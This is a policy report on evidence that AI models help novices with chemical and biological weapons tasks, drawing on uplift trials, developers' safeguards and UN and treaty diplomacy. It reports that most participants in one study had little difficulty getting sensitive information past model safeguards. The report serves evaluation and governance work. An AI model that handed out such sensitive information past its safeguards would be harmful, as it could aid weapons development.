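The assessment with the widest backing is the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at Bletchley Park. More than 30 people write it under Yoshua Bengio, and staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries with nominees on the advisory panel, along with the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The list includes China but not the United States or Russia. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research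 director at its national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in the report. A diplomat can therefore cite it as a broad expert assessment, but not as a position that 29 governments share. The listed reviewers of the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and RAND, but no weapons treaty body.

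Little controlled evidence existed when the interim edition came out in 2024. In the best-known trial, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The models used dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

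The first full edition followed in January 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were publishing a shorter update because the evidence was changing faster than a yearly report could follow. That update came out in October 2025 and a second followed in November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

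By February 2026 the writers thought that AI could probably give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though they wanted larger studies to confirm it. Models' scores against human experts, a trial that Anthropic ran on its own models, and the developers' precautions had changed their view. Earlier trials had found small effects or none, but in Anthropic's trial, models without the usual safeguards gave beginners substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

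The writers' view of the danger changed much less than their view of what models can do. They still saw "substantial uncertainty" about how far AI raises the overall risk, because an attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. They also wrote that governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, or may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The UN's Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, made a similar point that July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

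### Tests on paper and on screen

In the 2026 edition's most striking result, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists on virology exam questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Such questions are harder to answer from a textbook than questions of fact, because researchers usually learn troubleshooting through laboratory work.

The comparison has limits. On exams of this kind, experts typically had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague. The exams also supplied the questions, in technical language, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

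*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use the information AI models provide. The researchers, mainly from the company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science and programming experience, and each worked either only with AI or only without it.

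Beginners with AI were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. People may get better at using them with practice, so the uplift could grow even if the models stayed the same.

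The study is strong evidence that AI reduces the need for specialist knowledge in computer-based work. It was fairly small, participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online, but these flaws are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. But the tasks did not require anyone to handle a living organism.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that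 normally block dangerous questions, so those filters cannot explain the result.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five people without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had expected about 40 per cent of people with AI and 19 per cent of those without it to finish.

Because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level.

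Other measures suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them reached the step. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

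The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced the tasks separately rather than as one project. Almost everyone failed even with this head start, which can be read as reassuring. But the models date from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the result is a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

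The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design. The results came out later in the same month as the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which noted only that a study with Forum funding was under way. The report's next edition will have to weigh this trial against Anthropic's, which had more worrying results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the newer results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

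### Trials that ask people to plan an attack

A third kind of trial tests planning. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. No participant could have a degree in the subject, but all except those in the nuclear part needed at least one relevant college course. Some used a model from the start, while others first wrote a plan with ordinary internet search and then revised it with the model. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people create a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one.

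Specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. Clear instructions from a model evidently do not always lead to a better plan than a search engine does. Radiological weapons are also the only one of the four weapon types that no treaty specifically covers.

Planning trials cover more stages of an attack than laboratory trials can, including acquisition and delivery. However, specialists can only estimate whether a plan would work, because no one is allowed to test it.

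The developer Reflection ran a smaller planning trial before releasing its Beam model. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and its results were not statistically significant. Because the baseline was another AI model, the trial could show no added risk from Beam even if both models helped beginners a great deal.

### Safeguards without proof

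AI companies strengthened their precautions in 2025 without waiting for better trials. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the first of its models to trigger an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. The new measures included filters that check users' questions and the models' answers.

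These decisions are some evidence of risk because the companies had tested the models more closely than outsiders could. But whether a company concludes "we could not rule it out" depends partly on its tests. Without a good laboratory trial, a company may be unable to rule out a danger that does not exist, while one that does little testing may never report a danger at all. The decisions therefore justify precautions, but diplomats cannot use them to estimate how likely an attack has become.

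It is also hard to tell how well safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them. However, only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, so the figure is better evidence about ordinary safeguards than about the stronger ones Anthropic had just introduced.

The companies' precautions also do little about specialized biological design tools. Only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards, according to a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues. Researchers in another study judged that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. These tools are likely to matter more to trained scientists and government programs than to beginners, although chat interfaces are making some of them easier to use.

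### Why arms-control experts look at the whole weapon

Disarmament specialists tend to start with the weapon and ask which parts of making and using it AI could change. The most systematic example is *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organization. A US defense agency funded the study, which drew on interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Between 29 and 53 experts answered most of the core questions on biological weapons, and between 17 and 34 answered those on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

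The study divides weapons development into research, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery. The experts expected AI to help most with early research and planning, and much less with producing an agent in quantity, keeping it effective and spreading it. A large gain in the first stage may therefore change little if the later stages remain as hard. James Lewis's doubts about the usability of biological weapons also concern delivery.

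Bajema and Zarka also gave a technical reason for expecting uneven progress. AI learns from data, and civilian research produces plenty of data on proteins and genomes but very little on turning an agent into a weapon, because that work has few peaceful uses. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down.

The experts also considered intent. Terrorists have usually preferred methods they know, and guns and explosives are easier to get and control than chemical or biological weapons. The experts therefore saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to help people with intermediate skills most, such as scientists who understand an organism but have never built a weapon. A trial that recruits only beginners would miss that group.

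The argument about stages is sound, but it is less reassuring if AI helps a little with every stage. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of getting through the first of five stages and a 20 per cent chance at each of the other four, so that it succeeds about once in 1,250 tries. If AI made the first stage certain, the chance of success would only double, to one in 625. But if AI also raised each later stage from 20 to 30 per cent, the chance would rise to about one in 123, roughly ten times the original. This is why the modest gains that Hong and colleagues found across many laboratory steps are worth watching.

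Their trial also gives mixed evidence on how much tacit knowledge matters. Over half the beginners without AI managed to grow cells, a skill that people normally learn from a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the core sequence, which is what the Vienna experts would have predicted.

The Vienna study is a careful record of what knowledgeable people believed in 2025, but the team did not test any models. Respondents may have underestimated systems they had rarely used, just as AI specialists may underestimate how hard it is to make a weapon. Bajema and Zarka accepted that their assessment could change quickly, especially if AI begins to control capable laboratory robots. They recommended regularly testing many frontier models against a fixed baseline, which AI safety institutes would also want.

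Other arms-control researchers have been similarly cautious. In the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, which SIPRI hosts, Filippa Lentzos called for a nuanced, evidence-based understanding of the biological risk. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chapter on chemical weapons, saw emerging risks from governments and non-state actors and wanted regulation to prevent misuse.

### Why chemical weapons get less attention

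Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. One reason is that the worst biological attack could harm far more people. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, whereas an attacker needs more of a chemical weapon to cause more casualties. A company will therefore probably test for pandemic risks first.

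AI seems to offer less help with chemical weapons than with biological ones. The effective chemical agents are decades old, and Bajema and Zarka saw little incentive to invent new ones. The difficulties lie more in obtaining large quantities of ingredients and handling them without being poisoned or caught. Biology has also become digital faster than chemistry, which gives AI more data to work with.

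The chemical risk is still not small. Governments and terrorists have both used chemical weapons in recent decades, and researchers have shown that they could easily repurpose a tool for making molecules less toxic to make them more toxic. Bajema and Zarka warned that the focus on biology could divert attention from chemical and nuclear dangers. The Amazon trial is useful because it covers chemical weapons, but one planning exercise is limited evidence for a whole class of weapons, and the OPCW's scientists would have little else to compare it with.

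### What a diplomat can check

Diplomats have to rely on what testers publish, and testers also face limits. Bengio and colleagues warned that a realistic study of weapons assistance could inadvertently violate national security laws, the BWC or the CWC, so researchers test harmless substitutes. Some of the best information about government programs also remains classified.

A delegate can much more easily check a study's design, including which models the researchers used, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the comparison group had the internet or an older AI model. It also helps to know whether the researchers chose their main measure in advance. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before the trial began, but they produced their estimate of a 1.4-fold gain afterwards, so that estimate deserves less weight.

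Companies' own reports are harder to use. Gupta and colleagues cited a review that checked such reports against a standard checklist for chemical and biological testing and found that none met every criterion. A delegation could use the same checklist to ask a company what it left out, such as the number of participants or the exact baseline.

Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons experts are needed to judge whether it creates a real danger. Diplomats from the 29 countries on the International AI Safety Report's panel could put that question first to their own nominee and then to a national biodefense laboratory.

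They could also ask for a new trial. Hong and colleagues used stand-in tasks and published their design, so a government with a suitable teaching laboratory could repeat the trial with current models. The new trial would need more participants or easier tasks, because another one in which only nine people finished would settle very little.

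## How far apart arms-control diplomats and AI safety specialists are, and why

A government that wanted to repeat the laboratory trial with current models would need weapons experts and AI experts, who usually work for different agencies and attend different conferences. In the German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, Dan Hanfling and Adam Tewell blame the "silos" in which governments and others have built their defenses against biological risks.

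Some writers say arms-control diplomats and AI safety specialists barely meet. That was nearly true at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in summer 2025. AI companies have since begun sending people to Geneva, but the government institutes that test AI models still seem to be absent.

### Who appears in the records

Participant lists and event programs give a rough measure of contact.

| Record | AI specialists listed | Missing |
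|---|---|---|
| BWC working group, August 2025 | The founder of Concordia AI, in NTI's delegation | AI developers among the non-governmental groups; AI institute staff in the British and American delegations |
| OPCW working group on AI, 2025 | One member from Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Anthropic, and the British and American AI institutes |
| BWC annual meeting, December 2025 | Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and several AI safety groups | Any state delegate identified as coming from an AI institute |
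| Side events at the BWC working group, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Any speaker identified as coming from an AI institute |

The AI industry's presence at BWC meetings changed quickly in 2025. In August, the BWC Working Group's *List of participants* (2025) included no AI developer among the non-governmental groups. Four months later, the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional list of participants* (2025) included Anthropic's head of global affairs and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, with a slight error in the Forum's name. Both were in the delegation of INHR, a non-governmental organization, along with biosecurity researchers from Tianjin and Johns Hopkins universities and a retired Indian general.

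The meeting closed on its first day. Russia had raised procedural objections, and a 20-minute break for consultations lasted 90 minutes, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The United States did hold a side event on Trump's plan to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and sent an under secretary of state to it.

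By August 2026, AI developers had their own briefing for member states on what current systems can and cannot do in biology. The program on UNODA's website lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas UNIDIR's briefing in February had no speaker from a frontier developer. The developers' briefing lasted 45 minutes, began at nine in the morning and overlapped with another event. Three of that week's 12 side events had AI in their titles.

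The absence of the institutes is harder to explain. Britain listed 12 delegates in December 2025 and the United States 17, and every affiliation given is with a foreign affairs, defense, energy or health body. There is also little sign of weapons treaty bodies taking part in AI safety work, since none was among the listed reviewers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

This is a small sample, and most of it comes from one treaty. One of the lists is provisional, some delegates have no stated affiliation, and a program lists scheduled speakers, who may not all have attended. An expert at the British institute could also brief the delegation in London without going to Geneva.

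A fuller test would cover OPCW conferences and the guest lists of AI summits. It would also count how often developers' safety frameworks cite the treaties and how often BWC working papers cite model tests. CBW Events reported that the only working paper available when the August 2026 session opened came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities.

### Different ministries and calendars

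Part of the distance is physical, since the treaty talks are in Geneva and The Hague while most of the leading American developers are in and around San Francisco. The British AI institute belongs to the technology department and the American one to the Commerce Department, neither of which normally sends people to disarmament talks.

Governments can organize their delegations differently. In December 2025, the head of Kenya's science and research department led the country's delegation, which also included specialists in veterinary research, police forensics and industrial standards. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI institutes, so it could fairly easily add someone involved in that work.

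Timetables separate arms-control diplomats from AI safety specialists more than geography does. By August 2026 the BWC working group had spent 50 working days on its subjects over four years. It had missed a chance to finish in December 2025, when its session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The group's chair warned in August that some decisions might not take effect until the 2032 review conference unless the 2027 conference could act on them immediately. A company that replaces its leading model every few months will find it hard to justify keeping a good specialist in talks like these.

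Diplomats are short of time too. Some delegations have only one person available for most of a session. When the chair split the August talks into parallel groups, smaller delegations said privately that they could not follow them all. Even a 45-minute briefing on AI takes a lone delegate away from other work.

### Secrecy and the rules on who may attend

Someone who has tested an AI model for biological risks can tell diplomats very little about the tests, because the details could help an attacker. The Biological Weapons Convention's public meetings are streamed live on UN Web TV, and some of the governments attending accuse one another of weapons-related research. The tester can offer a general judgment, but the audience has no way to check it.

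Companies also have no participant category of their own at the BWC. The participant list has headings for member states, signatories, UN bodies, observers and non-governmental organizations, but none for businesses. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) recorded 30 non-governmental organizations and research institutes attending under its rules, and Anthropic attended through one of them. The August 2026 briefing also depended on the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which organized it.

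Contact therefore depends on a few organizations and often on the same people. Nicole Wheeler of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, was in NTI's delegation in August 2025 and INHR's that December, but not in Britain's. Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University was in both delegations and spoke at another side event in August 2026. This arrangement works as long as the people stay involved and the grants continue, but it doesn't give delegates from small countries an official to contact.

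### The same words with different meanings

Lawyers who work on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) judge an activity by its purpose, while AI evaluators judge a model by what it can do. If a company finds that its model can guide a beginner through most of the work of growing a dangerous virus, an evaluator sees a serious problem, but a lawyer sees no breach because nobody intends to make a weapon. A government that uses an old, mediocre model in a secret biological weapons program clearly violates the BWC, even though evaluators would find no dangerous capability in the model.

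Arms-control diplomats and AI safety specialists use some of the same words with different meanings, which can hide how far apart they are. Nuclear inspectors use "safeguards" to mean the accounting and inspections that show a country has not diverted material to weapons, while AI companies use it to mean the filters and training that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. In arms control, "verification" usually means checking whether a government has kept its promise, but a software engineer may use it to mean a proof that a program meets its specification.

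Diplomats are used to arguing about words, which can look strange to outsiders. In August 2026, delegates compared a text in all six official languages to settle whether "biannual" meant twice a year or every two years. The answer determined how often governments should report, so they were right to check, but an engineer watching the webcast might have concluded that nothing was happening.

### Different funders and careers

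Governments pay for much disarmament work. The European Union funds the UNODA events that explain science to diplomats, and an American defense agency paid for the Vienna study of AI and weapons development. AI safety research relies more on companies and private foundations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports both fields, had a biosecurity specialist in INHR's delegation.

Diplomats' careers also contribute to the gap, because those who learn how model testing works may soon change posts and have to explain it to their successors. Frederico Meyer, who chairs the BWC working group, had two earlier postings in Geneva, but he has also served in Iraq, the Soviet Union, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Morocco, China and Israel. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, which created the group, spent his last working day in Geneva at the August 2026 session, with the talks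 still unfinished.

AI researchers change jobs too, but they advance by publishing at technical conferences or improving a product. Spending a week listening to a dispute over transfer controls does little to help them do either.

### AI as a military technology

The UN's division of labor makes this worse. The First Committee has mostly treated AI as something armed forces use, in autonomous weapons, military decisions and nuclear command. A terrorist's misuse of a commercial chatbot falls outside its usual debates because it involves civilian AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is limited to civilian AI, could take up such a case, but Guterres did not mention chemical or biological weapons when he opened it.

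As a result, a diplomat who knows a lot about drones that choose their own targets may never have met anyone who tests chatbots for biological risks.

### The call for AI researchers to join arms control

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its diplomats and inspectors are not ready for AI. They presented their paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the AI field's main meetings. They conclude that AI researchers must help lead the technical work because they are the people who could define the new risks and find ways to measure them.

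Their best evidence concerns inspection. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Specialists built a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, and both governments could accept a physical reading. No comparable instrument exists for AI models. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept, let alone rival governments.

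Fujimoto and Benz propose three lines of research:

- tools for verifying AI risks, including a study of whether the computing power behind a military system predicts how dangerous it is
- ways for rival countries, and perhaps their AI systems, to cooperate
- methods for noticing when people are gradually losing control of military decisions

If computing power predicted danger, governments could agree to limit it and monitor one another's use. Such an agreement might work for large military systems, but it would do little to prevent biological misuse, which doesn't require the largest models.

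They also want AI researchers to learn how arms-control experts think about agreements, verification and deterrence. This may be uncomfortable, since they expect some newcomers to question the belief that peace depends on the ability to retaliate catastrophically. They point to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, as a place to talk.

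Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that a country that opens its military systems to inspection may reveal weaknesses to an enemy. They cite the BWC as a warning. Verification failed there because many governments and companies were involved, research capability had spread around the world, and the same work could serve peaceful or hostile ends. All of this also applies to AI, and software would be even harder to verify. They reply that the difficulties make the risk more urgent, which may be true but does not show that AI researchers can overcome these difficulties.

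The paper's larger weakness is its scope. It covers only AI that national armed forces develop, operate or use, which excludes a terrorist using a commercial chatbot. It also treats nuclear policy as a stand-in for policy on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The BWC may be a closer comparison for AI than nuclear treaties are, because knowledge of biology, like software, is much harder to count than missiles. Although the paper was written to bring the two fields together, it starts with military AI, as the First Committee usually does.

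Saric and colleagues would begin with biology. They want foreign ministries to appoint science attachés, train diplomats in the life sciences and put technical experts in their delegations. Two of them, Cédric Invernizzi and Mary Onsarigo, already do this work as scientists in the Swiss and Kenyan delegations. The BWC has had scientists like them for years, and governments could recruit AI testers for the same role.

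These writers disagree about whether new institutions are needed. Fujimoto and Benz think the world will probably need new ones for AI, and that better meetings would be a quicker first step. Hanfling and Tewell say the world needs closer cooperation among its existing biosecurity institutions, not more of them. Closer cooperation is cheaper and could start sooner, and some of it has begun. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss what AI means for nuclear and biological weapons, as Herzog and colleagues reported. During 2025 an unofficial working group on AI and biology also met experts around the BWC talks in Geneva and at an AI conference in Shanghai.

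### Reasons to keep some distance

Closer contact between arms-control diplomats and AI safety specialists increases the risk of leaks, because each person who learns exactly how a model helped with a dangerous task might reveal it. A small group of testers with security clearances can keep such details secret more easily than a network that covers companies, ministries and universities in dozens of countries.

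Distance can also help treaty bodies stay out of the contest between the United States and China over technology. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), an article in the Australian security publication *The Strategist*, suggested that the Australia Group should also watch over large language models. The group coordinates its members' export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. But the article noted that some people saw American limits on chip exports as a new kind of non-proliferation, while others saw "an economic war against China". The writers doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a control system while restricting China's access to chips.

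The BWC would handle that quarrel badly. Its members already disagree bitterly about sanctions and refused exports, which CBW Events called probably the most challenging issue before the working group. If they also had to decide who may buy advanced chips or download a model, the argument could block the scientific advisory mechanism that most of them want. The OPCW's study of AI had American funding and a Chinese host, and it probably helped that the group left politics to others.

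Another reason for caution is that experts may not be independent. An employee of an AI company might know its model better than anyone else and still be the wrong person to judge it. Delegates agree that experts in the proposed BWC mechanism should serve as individuals, but as of August 2026 they had not decided what to do if one concealed a conflict of interest.

These are good reasons to restrict test details, keep chip disputes out of the treaties and limit the companies' influence over scientific advice, but not to keep the institutes' staff away from treaty meetings. Britain's BWC delegation already includes a biologist from its defense laboratory, who presumably knows things that should be kept from Russia and Iran. A model tester could join the delegation under the same rules.

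## What the General Assembly has been willing to adopt

Universal rules need votes in the General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one, so they are harder to achieve than steps a government can take alone, such as adding an AI model tester to its delegation. Since 2024 the Assembly has adopted resolutions on civilian AI and on military AI, and it adopts resolutions on chemical and biological weapons every year. By the end of 2025 it had not adopted a resolution devoted to the risk that AI could help someone make those weapons.

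### Civilian AI in 2024

China News Service reported that on 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, and did so by consensus. The United States proposed the resolution, which dealt with how "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI could help countries develop. In July the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, also without a vote. Both texts exclude the military domain, and neither connects AI with chemical or biological weapons.

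The resolution could have excluded military uses and still named chemical and biological weapons, as ministers did in a statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But the ministers needed far fewer governments to agree. A consensus resolution had to be acceptable to every member state, including China and Russia, and few of them had reason to object to a text about sustainable development.

### Three years of resolutions on military AI

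South Korea and the Netherlands brought the first resolution on AI in the military domain to the First Committee in autumn 2024. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 6 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the text listed risks such as an arms race, miscalculation and "proliferation to non-State actors". That last phrase is the closest the text comes to terrorism, but in context it concerns the spread of military AI, not a civilian model that helps someone make a toxin.

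The Assembly adopted the text that December as Resolution 79/239 and adopted its successor, Resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025. The second vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Of the five opponents, Israel and North Korea are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

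Resolution 80/58 places few demands on states. It encourages them to "pursue national, regional, subregional and global efforts" to deal with the opportunities and challenges of military AI. It also set up a three-day meeting for governments to discuss "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", as quoted by UNODA. The meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, was the first of its kind under the UN (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

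On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third version with 171 votes in favor, up slightly from 163 or 166 (sources differ) in the committee vote a year earlier. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reported that the new version adds a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI.

In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate said the sponsors had proposed small steps, without assuming a particular end point, because some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. This slow approach keeps a large majority together, but after three years states have still agreed only to keep talking.

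The Assembly has gone further on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision. In a 2025 resolution, adopted by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, it called for work to be completed on the elements of a possible legal instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States and Russia voted against this resolution too, and China abstained.

These texts, and the Assembly's regular ones on weapons of mass destruction (WMD), come close to AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in different ways.

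| Resolution | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Closest connection |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI, two texts, 2024 | No vote | None |
| Military AI (79/239), 2024 | 165–2–6 in committee | Spread of military AI to "non-State actors" |
| Military AI (80/58), 2025 | 167–5–5 | General "opportunities and challenges" of military AI |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Spread to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" |
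| Science and technology in disarmament, 2025 | No vote | States' rights and duties under the weapons treaties |
| Keeping WMD from terrorists, 2025 | No vote | Technologies used to make the weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), 2025 | No vote | Support for a treaty whose ban covers AI-designed agents |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 2025 | 155–9–11 | Support for a treaty whose ban covers AI-designed chemicals |

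### What the opponents objected to

The United States voted for the first resolution on military AI in 2024, under President Biden, and against the second in 2025, under President Trump. Its delegation said the second text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

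The American delegation was objecting to where the text might lead. The resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting, but each year's version has added a little more process. The same objection would apply, probably with more force, to a resolution asking countries to agree on how developers should test models for weapons risks, because that would directly affect American companies, whereas the military text mostly concerns armed forces.

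Russia's delegate said the draft promoted a purely Western idea of "responsible use" and exaggerated the dangers of military AI. The delegate argued that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors. Russia also objected to including businesses, academics and other non-governmental groups in the discussions, and said the Disarmament Commission, which is open to all UN members, could hold the same discussions at no extra cost.

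The objection to outsiders taking part would be especially damaging in a debate on chemical and biological misuse. Governments can discuss their own armed forces' use of AI among themselves, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about what their models can do. A meeting that excluded the companies would have to rely on summaries published by a few institutes.

Iran, which abstained, thought it was too early to say that existing international law fully applies to AI. It also insisted that all states have a right to develop new technologies and that a few countries must not monopolize them. Its delegate found "responsible" use ambiguous and suspected that the concept would restrict some countries more than others.

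Belarus came closest to discussing chemical weapons. It complained that the draft did not define its main terms or distinguish between fields such as conventional and chemical weapons, which need different rules. The criticism is fair, because an AI system that helps a commander choose targets has little in common, beyond the software, with one that helps a chemist design a compound.

Belarus wanted to send the subject to the Disarmament Commission and to the expert group on autonomous weapons. The expert group works under a treaty on conventional weapons, so it would be poorly suited to discussing toxins. The Commission could discuss almost any subject, but it has no inspectors or laboratories and no authority over the BWC or the CWC.

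### Why the WMD resolutions are hard to change

In 2025 the First Committee approved 63 drafts, and delegates demanded a vote on all or part of 49 of them. Only 14 passed without a vote, including the texts on science and technology, on WMD and terrorists, and on the BWC, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A sponsor who added a paragraph on AI to one of these texts could easily lose that consensus, so sponsors have a good reason to leave the wording alone.

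The General Assembly does not adopt its resolution on the CWC by consensus, so a new paragraph on AI would not break one. Delegates demanded separate votes on 13 of the resolution's paragraphs, and two of those received only 81 votes in the Assembly. For years the main dispute has been over who used chemical weapons, especially in Syria. A paragraph on AI would be a minor addition, but many delegations would judge it by who proposed it.

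India sponsors the resolution on science and technology, which seems a natural place to address AI-assisted weapons. The Secretary-General's reports under it have covered AI as well as advances in biology and chemistry. But France's statement on the 2025 text, made on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States, dealt with access to technology. The three governments said that none of the BWC, the CWC and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a state the right to obtain sensitive technology or materials from another.

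The same dispute over access has slowed the BWC working group. To keep the resolution's consensus, a paragraph on AI would have to satisfy both the governments that want to limit who gets biological design tools and those that suspect safety is an excuse for restricting access.

The resolution on terrorists looks more promising. India sponsors it too, and for many years its text has urged governments to keep terrorists from getting both the weapons and "materials and technologies related to their manufacture". The drafters probably didn't have general-purpose chatbots in mind, but the phrase could reasonably cover an AI system that gives substantial help with making a weapon. The resolution also already concerns the kind of user AI evaluators worry about most.

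But the New Delhi summit showed that India has other priorities in AI. If India kept its approaches to AI and terrorism separate, another government would have to propose the change and persuade India to accept it.

### AI and chemical or biological weapons in the 2025 debates

The First Committee had plenty of time to discuss the danger in 2025. Its rapporteur counted 156 statements in the general debate and 471 in the discussions on particular subjects, up from 435 the year before. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, wrote that in the debates on AI, cyberspace and outer space, most states pleaded for an end to current wars fought with existing weapons. Delegates whose countries are at war may not consider terrorists' future use of chatbots the most urgent problem.

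Some people did connect AI with chemical or biological weapons. The United States presented AI as part of the solution when it promoted its plan for checking compliance with the BWC. Hong Li of the OPCW warned that chatbots could help people make chemical weapons, but did so at an event on the sidelines of the committee. The OPCW is not a UN member state, so a government would have to turn that warning into a draft resolution and find co-sponsors for it.

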